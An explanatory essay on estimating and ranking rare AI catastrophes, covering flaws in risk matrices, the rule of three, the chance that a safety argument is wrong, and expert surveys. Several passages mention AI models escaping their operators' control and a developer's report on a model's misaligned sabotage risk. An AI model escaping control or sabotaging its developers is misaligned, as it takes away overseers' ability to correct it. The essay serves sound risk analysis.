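Every rule for avoiding ruin therefore needs a way to exclude far-fetched disasters. Gardiner applies his principle only to realistic threats. Taleb and colleagues ask whether harm could spread through a whole system. A monster in Loch Ness, for example, could hurt only people at the lake, even if it existed. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can often tell whether harm could spread from the way a system is connected, without calculating any probability.

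But people who take ruin equally seriously can reach opposite conclusions. Taleb and colleagues consider genetically modified crops a clear case for precaution, because engineers bypass the slow process of natural selection that weeds out harmful changes. Weitzman also appealed to natural selection, but he considered these crops much less worrying than climate change. He reasoned that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so a plant designed to suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete the wild plants that survived. He also thought that breeders could add genes to stop the crops from reproducing.

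AI has no comparable natural record to argue about. A regulator who bans a model because it might escape its operators' control, but ignores the critic of the spreadsheet assistant, has made a rough judgement that one story is likely enough to be credible and the other is not. This judgement takes less precision than an expected-loss calculation, since the regulator need not decide whether the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. But it does require some evidence that the chance is not as low as the spreadsheet assistant's.

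## Whether a likelihood-times-impact score ranks rare catastrophes correctly

Once a disaster counts as credible, a security team ranks it against the organisation's other risks, usually by risk score. Because the score's formula looks like the one for expected loss, people often take the score for a rough estimate of expected loss.

The invented developer's three risks show how much the two can differ. If a life is worth $10 million, the pandemic's expected loss of 100 lives a year equals $1 billion.

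| Risk | Score | Result | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: data leak | 12 | treat | $1.5 million |
| B: cyberattack aided by the model | 15 | treat first | $30 million |
| C: pandemic aided by the model | 5 | accept | $1 billion |

The pandemic makes up about 97% of the combined expected loss, yet it is the only risk the developer may accept without treatment. This result depends little on the value assigned to a life, since the pandemic has the largest expected loss at any value above $300,000.

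Regulators and companies use grids like the developer's. On the 5 × 5 grid in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B*, a rare event with very high impact scores 5 and a likely event with medium impact scores 12, the same scores as the pandemic and the data leak. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) reports that organisations also rely heavily on subjective likelihood and impact scoring for AI. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a more elaborate score for AI systems, drawing on more than 1,200 recorded incidents, but its first layer still multiplies an adjusted likelihood by impact.

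### Ranks, ceilings and floors

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why multiplying rating points is a mistake. Weights and probabilities are on a ratio scale, where 4 is twice as much as 2, so multiplying them is meaningful. Rating points are on an ordinal scale, which gives only the order, like places in a race. The runner who comes fourth has not taken four times as long as the winner. Multiplying rating points treats the gaps between ranks as if they were amounts.

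This distorts the comparison between the leak and the pandemic because it shrinks the difference in damage far more than the difference in likelihood. The leak is 3,000 times as likely as the pandemic and gets four times as many likelihood points. The pandemic would do two million times as much damage ($10 trillion against $5 million) but gets only five impact points to the leak's three.

This is partly because the top impact category covers everything from $100 million up, so the pandemic would still get five points if it killed everyone alive.

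The lowest likelihood category has no floor. Chances of 1 in 2,000 and one in a billion both get one point, which is why the two safeguards in the earlier example left the pandemic's score at 5. This can also make a risk seem larger than it is. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing $200 million has an expected loss of $200 a year, but it gets the same score as the pandemic. Because the likelihood and impact categories are both open-ended, almost any amount of risk can fall in that cell.

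### Cox's results

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs share a rating. Others have different ratings, but their cells cover overlapping ranges of risk, so the lower-rated hazard may be the larger one. Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes, as the developer's matrix does with the pandemic and the $200 risk.

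One of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably give both the highest frequency rating, and it rates the second as more severe because each spill is larger, so the second gets the higher priority. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

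A developer might try to avoid accepting a pandemic by colouring the cell for rare, very severe events red, meaning unacceptable. Cox proved that this makes a matrix inconsistent. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, sets out the proof, which starts from three requirements for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
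- Moving gradually towards higher likelihood and higher impact never leads straight from green to red.
- Equal risks get the same colour at the red and green ends of the scale, as far as the square cells allow.

A matrix that meets all three must have green cells along its entire lowest-likelihood row. Likelihoods in that row go down to zero, so even its highest-impact cell contains some near-zero risks. If that cell were red, some red risks would be smaller than some green ones.

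The New Zealand Government's rule that the lowest likelihood must be acceptable at any impact leads to the same row of green cells. This is fairly harmless where the impact scale has a known maximum, as Cox's does, and the lowest likelihood category is narrow, because even the worst risk in the row is then small. The developer's grid has no maximum, so the developer must either accept the pandemic risk or colour the grid inconsistently and reject many trivial risks. Adding categories would help, but recolouring the existing ones can't solve the problem.

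### When a coin toss would do better

Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, which means that the more severe risks tend to be the rarer ones. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk that is high on both is rated high, one that is high on neither is rated low, and the others are rated medium. Suppose also that for every risk on the list, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. Here are two of them:

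| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.15 | 0.60 | medium | 0.09 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.40 | low | 0.14 |

P gets the higher rating although Q is the larger risk. The same happens with every other pair on this list that has one medium and one low rating, because the product is always below 0.125 for a medium risk and above it for a low one. Using the matrix to pick the larger risk in these pairs is therefore worse than tossing a coin, since the coin would be right half the time and the matrix is always wrong.

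The matrix overrates the rarer, more severe risk in this example, whereas the developer's score underrated the pandemic. Negative correlation therefore makes a ranking unreliable, but the error can go either way. Nearly any grid will correctly order two risks when one is both likelier and worse. If one is likelier and the other is worse, the correct order depends on how much likelier and how much worse, and broad categories discard that information.

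Wolters Kluwer, an information-services company, quotes Cox as writing that risk matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact are positively correlated. But he thinks negative correlation may be common in practice, for example where a list mixes rare disasters with frequent minor events. A frontier AI developer's list of risks fits this description closely, with data leaks and service failures at one end and pandemics at the other.

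In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) suggest that organisations' most serious hazards are rare because organisations have worked hardest to prevent them. The paper tests Cox's warning on Canadian data about twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions, including HIV, hepatitis and syphilis. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

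Range compression was clear, since the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. But the two infections rated medium did carry larger risks than those rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by adding four hypothetical infections, generated from a curve they had fitted to the data. They concluded that public health bodies should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

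This is good evidence that Cox's worst case need not occur in practice. It is weaker evidence about AI. The researchers had frequencies for all twelve infections, and their severity scale covered only four powers of ten. The developer's three risks cover more than six powers of ten, and an estimate of extinction would add several more.

### Matrices in the oil industry

Oil companies also face rare disasters among many routine losses, and they use risk matrices heavily. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study of these matrices by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They selected 30 papers from a petroleum engineering database that recommended matrices as good practice and showed one in use. Most of the matrices were coloured inconsistently, and some red cells represented smaller risks than some yellow ones.

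The ceiling problem appears here too. If the top category on a matrix starts at $20 million, a company gives a $20 million loss the same impact rating as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP.

The study also found that rankings depend on how a company numbers its categories. Most of the 30 papers gave more points to likelier and more severe events, but five numbered them the other way, so that the lowest score was the worst. If the AI developer reverses its scales without changing its estimates, the leak scores 2 × 3 = 6, the cyberattack 3 × 1 = 3 and the pandemic 5 × 1 = 5. The pandemic then becomes a higher priority than the leak.

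Thomas and colleagues also varied the boundaries between categories and found that small changes could greatly alter the ranking. For instance, if the developer moves the boundary between two and three likelihood points from 1% to 5%, the cyberattack's 3% chance scores two points instead of three. Its total score drops from 15 to 10, which puts it behind the data leak.

Supporters of risk matrices often say that matrices make risks easier to discuss, which may be true. Thomas and colleagues looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk decisions and found none. That doesn't prove that matrices make decisions worse, since a company without one might not compare its risks at all.

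### A rare death in the original NIST matrix

US government guidance on information security used a similar matrix for ten years. Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa (2002), in *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, wrote the original Special Publication 800-30 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their sample matrix multiplies a number for likelihood by a number for impact:

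| Likelihood | Low impact (10) | Medium impact (50) | High impact (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 10: low | 50: medium | 100: high |
| Medium (0.5) | 5: low | 25: medium | 50: medium |
| Low (0.1) | 1: low | 5: low | 10: low |

An unlikely event with the highest impact scores 0.1 × 100 = 10, the top of the low range. The guide's definition of high impact includes human death, so an unlikely death gets the same score as a very likely loss of some minor equipment. When a risk is low, the official who authorises the system must decide whether to take further action or accept the risk, so the official may accept an unlikely death but does not have to.

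The guide defines likelihood in words, although the numbers in the left column look like probabilities. Likelihood is low if the attacker lacks motivation or ability, or if safeguards would prevent or significantly impede the attack. An agency could therefore enter 0.1 both for an event with a 1 in 20 chance and for one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. NIST withdrew the guide in September 2012 and replaced it with a revised edition, so the matrix is not current US advice, but it shows how an influential body once handled rare, severe events.

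### An AI hazard score from 1 to 64

The chip designer NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models, applies a longer formula to AI. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the company's method in a version that applies from August 2025. They define risk as likelihood times severity times observability, and calculate it as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

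Each hazard gets five ratings:

| Factor | Lowest points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low probability) | 4 (high probability) |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient) | 2 (permanent) |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easily detectable) | 2 (latent fault) |
| Predictability | 0.5 (localised) | 2 (random) |

Scores range from 1 to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). None of the ratings measures how many people a hazard would hurt. Severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives, so one permanent injury and a million deaths can score the same.

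A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random. A data leak of medium probability scores 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 if it is permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect and rated in the middle for predictability, so it would rank above any very improbable catastrophe.

Multiplying by observability causes another problem. Krisper objects to a similar factor in failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method, because detecting a hazard does not make it less severe. Detection helps if someone can still act on it. A company that spots misuse early can block the user, but health authorities that notice a virus after its release may only be able to limit the damage.

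Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figure for a single risk gives little insight, and that relative levels across models and kinds of risk are far more valuable. That is a sensible way to read any score, but it makes the order of the scores more important, and likelihood-times-impact scores rank rare catastrophes incorrectly.

However, NVIDIA does not base the decision on this score alone. It says it is not currently developing frontier models, but it would put any such model in the highest of five risk categories because of what the model might do. The model would then need a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval, and ordinary safeguards would not lower its category. This protects against a misleadingly low score if the committee considers more than the score.

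### Adding points on logarithmic scales

Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox instead advises organisations to use matrices "with caution" and to explain the judgements built into them. Julian Talbot, who defends matrices from a practitioner's point of view, objects that Cox's paper relies on a poor example of a consequence scale. He also regards the matrix as one step before evaluation, and argues that multiplying likelihood by consequence sets users up to fail.

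ISO/IEC 27005 addresses part of the problem by warning against symmetrical matrices, which give a rare, very severe event the same level as a frequent, minor one. It also allows organisations to add the likelihood and impact scores if their scales are logarithmic.

On a logarithmic scale, each extra point multiplies the quantity by a fixed number, usually ten, so adding points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. For example, 100 (two zeros) times 1,000 (three zeros) is 100,000 (five zeros). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of bands on such a scale, with a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year and a severity between one and ten deaths.

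The AI developer's scales are close to logarithmic, since most categories are ten times as large as the one below. The developer can repair them by adding the points instead of multiplying them, and by extending the scales so that they no longer have open ends. The extended impact scale goes up by one point for every tenfold increase, so the cyberattack's $1 billion gets six points and the pandemic's $10 trillion gets ten. The extended likelihood scale goes down by one point for every tenfold decrease, through zero and into negative numbers. The pandemic's 1 in 10,000 still gets one point. The two highest likelihood categories become a single band from 10% to 100%, which gets four points.

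| Risk | Original scales, multiplied | Original scales, added | Extended scales, multiplied | Extended scales, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data leak | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| B: cyberattack | 15 | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| C: pandemic | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

The pandemic ranks last in every column except the final one. The ranking matches the order of expected losses only if the developer adds the points instead of multiplying ranks and also extends the scales, so that a $10 trillion loss no longer falls in the same category as a $100 million loss.

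With the new scoring, a total of 11 corresponds to an expected loss between $1 billion and $100 billion a year, and both limits fall by a factor of ten for each point lower. Two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold, and a risk can have a larger expected loss than one whose total is a point higher. But when totals differ by two or more, as they do here, the risk with the higher total always has the larger expected loss.

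The score also reflects the safeguards. If they cut the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the likelihood points fall from 1 to −1 and the total falls from 11 to 9. The developer could also set a meaningful acceptance criterion. If it accepted only totals of 6 or less, each accepted risk would have an expected loss below $1 million a year, and the pandemic risk, at 9, would need more treatment even after the two safeguards.

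A risk owner who sees totals of 9 and 11 could still easily think that the second risk is only slightly larger, when it is about a hundred times as large on average. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people to see how the design of a matrix affects understanding. They based their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category is five times the one below. People understood the comparisons better when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than when they were 1 to 5. An AI developer could similarly label its categories 1, 10, 100 and so on, but it would then have to multiply the labels instead of adding them.

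The repaired score still ranks by expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing $10 billion gets the same total as the pandemic, 11. An organisation that wants to give extra weight to avoiding very large accidents has to add a separate rule. The repair also depends on the developer's estimate that the pandemic's chance is 1 in 10,000. A team using the original scale only had to judge that the chance was below 0.1%, but with the extended scale it has to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and each tenfold error changes the total by a point.

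### Splitting a risk into smaller ones

Even a team with good estimates can change a risk's score by dividing the risk into several entries. Most organisations keep a risk register, a list with one entry and one score for each risk. The cyberattack in the example has a 3% chance and, on the original scales, a score of 15. Suppose the team replaces this entry with forty, one for each kind of target: hospitals, ports, water companies and so on. If the kinds are equally likely and at most one attack happens in a year, each entry has a 0.075% chance, which earns one likelihood point. The loss would still be $1 billion, so each entry scores 1 × 5 = 5.

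All forty now score below the acceptance criterion of 6, so the developer may accept every one without treatment, although their combined chance is still 3% and their expected loss still totals $30 million a year.

A developer could split a risk into narrow scenarios on purpose to lower their scores, but a careful team could also do so innocently. The more it distinguishes between attackers, targets and methods, the less likely each scenario becomes. A hasty team that writes only "cyberattack aided by the model" gets a score of 15 and has to act.

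Logarithmic scales make splitting harder but don't prevent it. Each of the forty entries would get a total of 1 + 6 = 7 on the extended scales, just above the criterion. With four hundred entries, each would have a 0.0075% chance and a total of 6, so the developer could accept them all. A limit on expected loss has the same weakness if it applies to each entry separately, since each of the forty has an expected loss of only $750,000 a year.

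Anyone can add up expected losses and find that forty times $750,000 is $30 million again, but rating points can't be checked this way. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment techniques that lists "risks cannot be aggregated" among the limitations of matrices, so no number of low risks adds up to a medium one. Kaplan and Garrick's curve avoids the problem because drawing it requires adding up the probabilities of separate scenarios.

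A developer that wants to keep its scores can do the same by grouping the entries that lead to a similar harm, adding up their probabilities and scoring the group once. This turns the forty entries back into a single cyberattack with a 3% chance and a score of 15. It only works if the team recorded the probabilities as well as the points.

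## Whether the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe can be estimated

A developer can estimate the chance of a data leak by counting past leaks, but it has no record of pandemics that an AI model helped to start. The hypothetical developer assumed a figure of 1 in 10,000 a year. A real developer would have to get its figure from testing, an argument about how the disaster might happen, or expert judgement.

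### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a system has run n times without failing, that every run has the same chance p of failure, and that the runs are independent. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

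p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1% per run. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in a million per year, the developer would need about three million system-years (one system running for one year) without a failure.

A pump manufacturer can collect system-years quickly by running thousands of pumps side by side, but this doesn't work for a catastrophe that affects everyone. Suppose three million copies of a model run for a year and no pandemic follows. The rule of three puts the chance of a pandemic below 1 in a million per copy per year. But the developer will run three million copies next year too, so the upper bound for all of them together is three pandemics a year. However the developer divides up its experience, one year without a catastrophe shows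 only that catastrophes don't happen several times a year. Lowering the bound to 0.3% a year would take a thousand years without a catastrophe.

Aircraft engineers met the same problem when computers began to control flight. Civil aircraft must commonly have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. It is much harder to show that software meets it. If an engineer knows only that a program has run for some number of hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as many hours again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the engineer must therefore first observe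 a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight program with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure is still too few for a reliable estimate.

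Fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the frequent bugs first and the rare ones take longer and longer to appear. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation standard once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

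The developer's track record is also evidence of a system's safety, but it is weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a method has produced n safe products in n attempts. That observer should put the chance that the next product is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an AI developer had released ten safe models in a row, the eleventh would have a 1 in 12 chance of failure, assuming it was similar to the first ten.

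Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small software repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so engineers can rely on earlier test results only as far as they trust the repair. Training a new AI model changes far more than a repair does. Developers also replace their models within months, so each model has little time to build up an operating record.

Test results are also valid only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. Engineers can record a flight computer's inputs on real flights, but an AI model's inputs come partly from people trying to make it fail. Suppose a filter misses one in a million of the dangerous requests in a test set. The developer can run three million test requests fairly cheaply and confirm that the rate is about that low. But an attacker who finds a request that gets through can send it repeatedly and share it with others, and for everyone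 who uses it, the filter's failure rate is close to 100%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An engineer can be confident in a system after a short test if there was already good reason for confidence, but the test then adds very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer runs a program for a thousand hours without failure and wants to claim an even chance that it will run for a million more. The engineer essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins. A very low estimate for a rare disaster therefore depends mostly on an argument that can be wrong.

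Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this, of which the earlier safety-case calculation is an instance. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

A risk assessment that arrives at a probability of catastrophe has only estimated P(X | A), the probability if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose that this is 1 in a million, that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The total is

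0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times the stated estimate. About nine tenths of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its analysis and lowered the first figure from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 in a million to 10 in a million.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though a mistake can kill.

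An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

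Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. One influential paper put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

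The safety argument had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so they would see the same evidence even if most planets had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, and corrected for it. Their revised bound was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year.

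So a flawed argument need not mean that the danger is real, and the formula depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to give this. With the other two figures unchanged, it makes a large difference:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
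| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |

A developer can therefore use the formula to recognise an estimate that is too low to be credible, but not to work out the true risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure, which describes only how safe the collider would be if every assumption behind it were true.

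Some critics object that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so nearly any mistake will have made the estimate too low. Others worry that the same reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer, much as the defender of the spreadsheet assistant did, that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. That reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how dropping one would cause a disaster, but it is less useful for an AI model that can explain laboratory techniques.

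A flaw in one argument is less likely to undermine a conclusion if several independent arguments support it. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole it made would evaporate, and that one that didn't would probably carry an electric charge and so behave differently. They added that if both claims were wrong, black holes from natural collisions would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues thought this much better than a single argument, but still not enough to settle the matter.

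### A "very low" risk under review

AI developers' arguments are much less rigorous than a physicist's. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside evaluator METR, describes how much of that conclusion depended on a single survey.

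Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic asked 16 employees instead. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would give the same answer as one who put it at 1 in 1,000.

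Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, but thought such follow-ups could lead people to understate the risk. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

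METR also disputed Anthropic's inference that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate AI research. A model that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction might still speed up AI progress enormously.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a whole field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence about ability, since a model that could replace researchers would probably do so often and visibly, but a record without incidents is much weaker evidence about rare events. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from the same model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", and said it would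 have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. By the rule of three, several weeks without an incident is too short a record to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in a million.

The reviews cover Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they do not vouch for the stronger models that Anthropic has built since.

### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

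Engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters before, and some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

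The Shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' had been. The engineers gave Feynman their figures after the first loss, so hindsight may have helped them. But NASA could have made a similar estimate before the first launch, using the record of earlier rockets. About 4% of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, and Feynman estimated that special care might reduce this to around 1%.

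*Challenger* is sometimes used as a model for thinking about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that NASA's engineers had evidence for their probabilities, whereas nobody has it for AI. It replies that the difference is one of degree, since the Shuttle had not been through large statistical trials either. Even without such trials, NASA's engineers could draw on the record of 2,900 earlier rockets, but an assessor of AI has no similar record of machines that sometimes escaped their operators and caused a catastrophe.

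The nuclear industry estimated its risks more carefully. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total. At that rate there should have been about 0.7 core melts. How many there were depends on who is counting:

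| What to count | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Damaged reactors, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |

One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so an analyst could count them as a single accident, but a company with six reactors on one coast might want them counted separately because it needs to know how many it could lose. A critic of the 1975 study might add earlier accidents in which part of a core melted, such as those at France's Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980. A defender might leave out Chernobyl, because the study modelled two American plants and nobody would have licensed a Soviet design in the United States. The defender could also point out that operators improved their plants after each accident, so the record makes today's reactors look worse than they are.

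On either count in the table, the 1975 estimate was too low by a factor of between four and seven, while NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The comparison gives some support to breaking a risk into steps and estimating each one, but the nuclear engineers had failure records for their pumps and valves and knew roughly what a meltdown would involve.

### What experts estimate for AI

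AI has no record of catastrophes or catalogue of parts to estimate from, so researchers have turned to expert opinion. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of risk assessment methods from other industries, strongly recommends the Delphi technique to AI developers. Experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to the most senior expert.

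*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study of AI risks. The MIT-led team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran the study in three rounds between September and November 2025. It sorted AI risks into 24 kinds. For each kind they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each kind.

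The experts did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, and again on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Kind of risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
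| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Even with pragmatic measures, none was below 5%.

In these figures, "catastrophic" covers events as different as more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, and comparable harm to democracy or privacy. A long wave of AI-assisted fraud could meet the definition without killing anyone. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not the chance that AI helps to kill a million people, and a developer could not use it as the likelihood of a pandemic in a risk score.

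The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts mostly agreed on the typical level of harm but diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. A few high answers can raise an average substantially. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the average is about 10% and the median is 1%. The study's confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15% to 27.5%, measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual opinions.

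Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. They add that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe than the survey did, such as 800 million deaths, so their estimates do not directly contradict the survey's.

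*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on a narrower question: the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The survey covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

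Most survey participants thought AI would not match the virologists on this test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

### Forecasts that somebody has scored

Nobody can yet check how accurate the catastrophe forecasts are. At 0.3% a year, an epidemic of this kind would happen about once in 330 years, so a 2028 without one would be almost as likely under a forecast of 1% as under a forecast of 0.005%. Researchers can, however, check forecasts of events that would lead up to a catastrophe.

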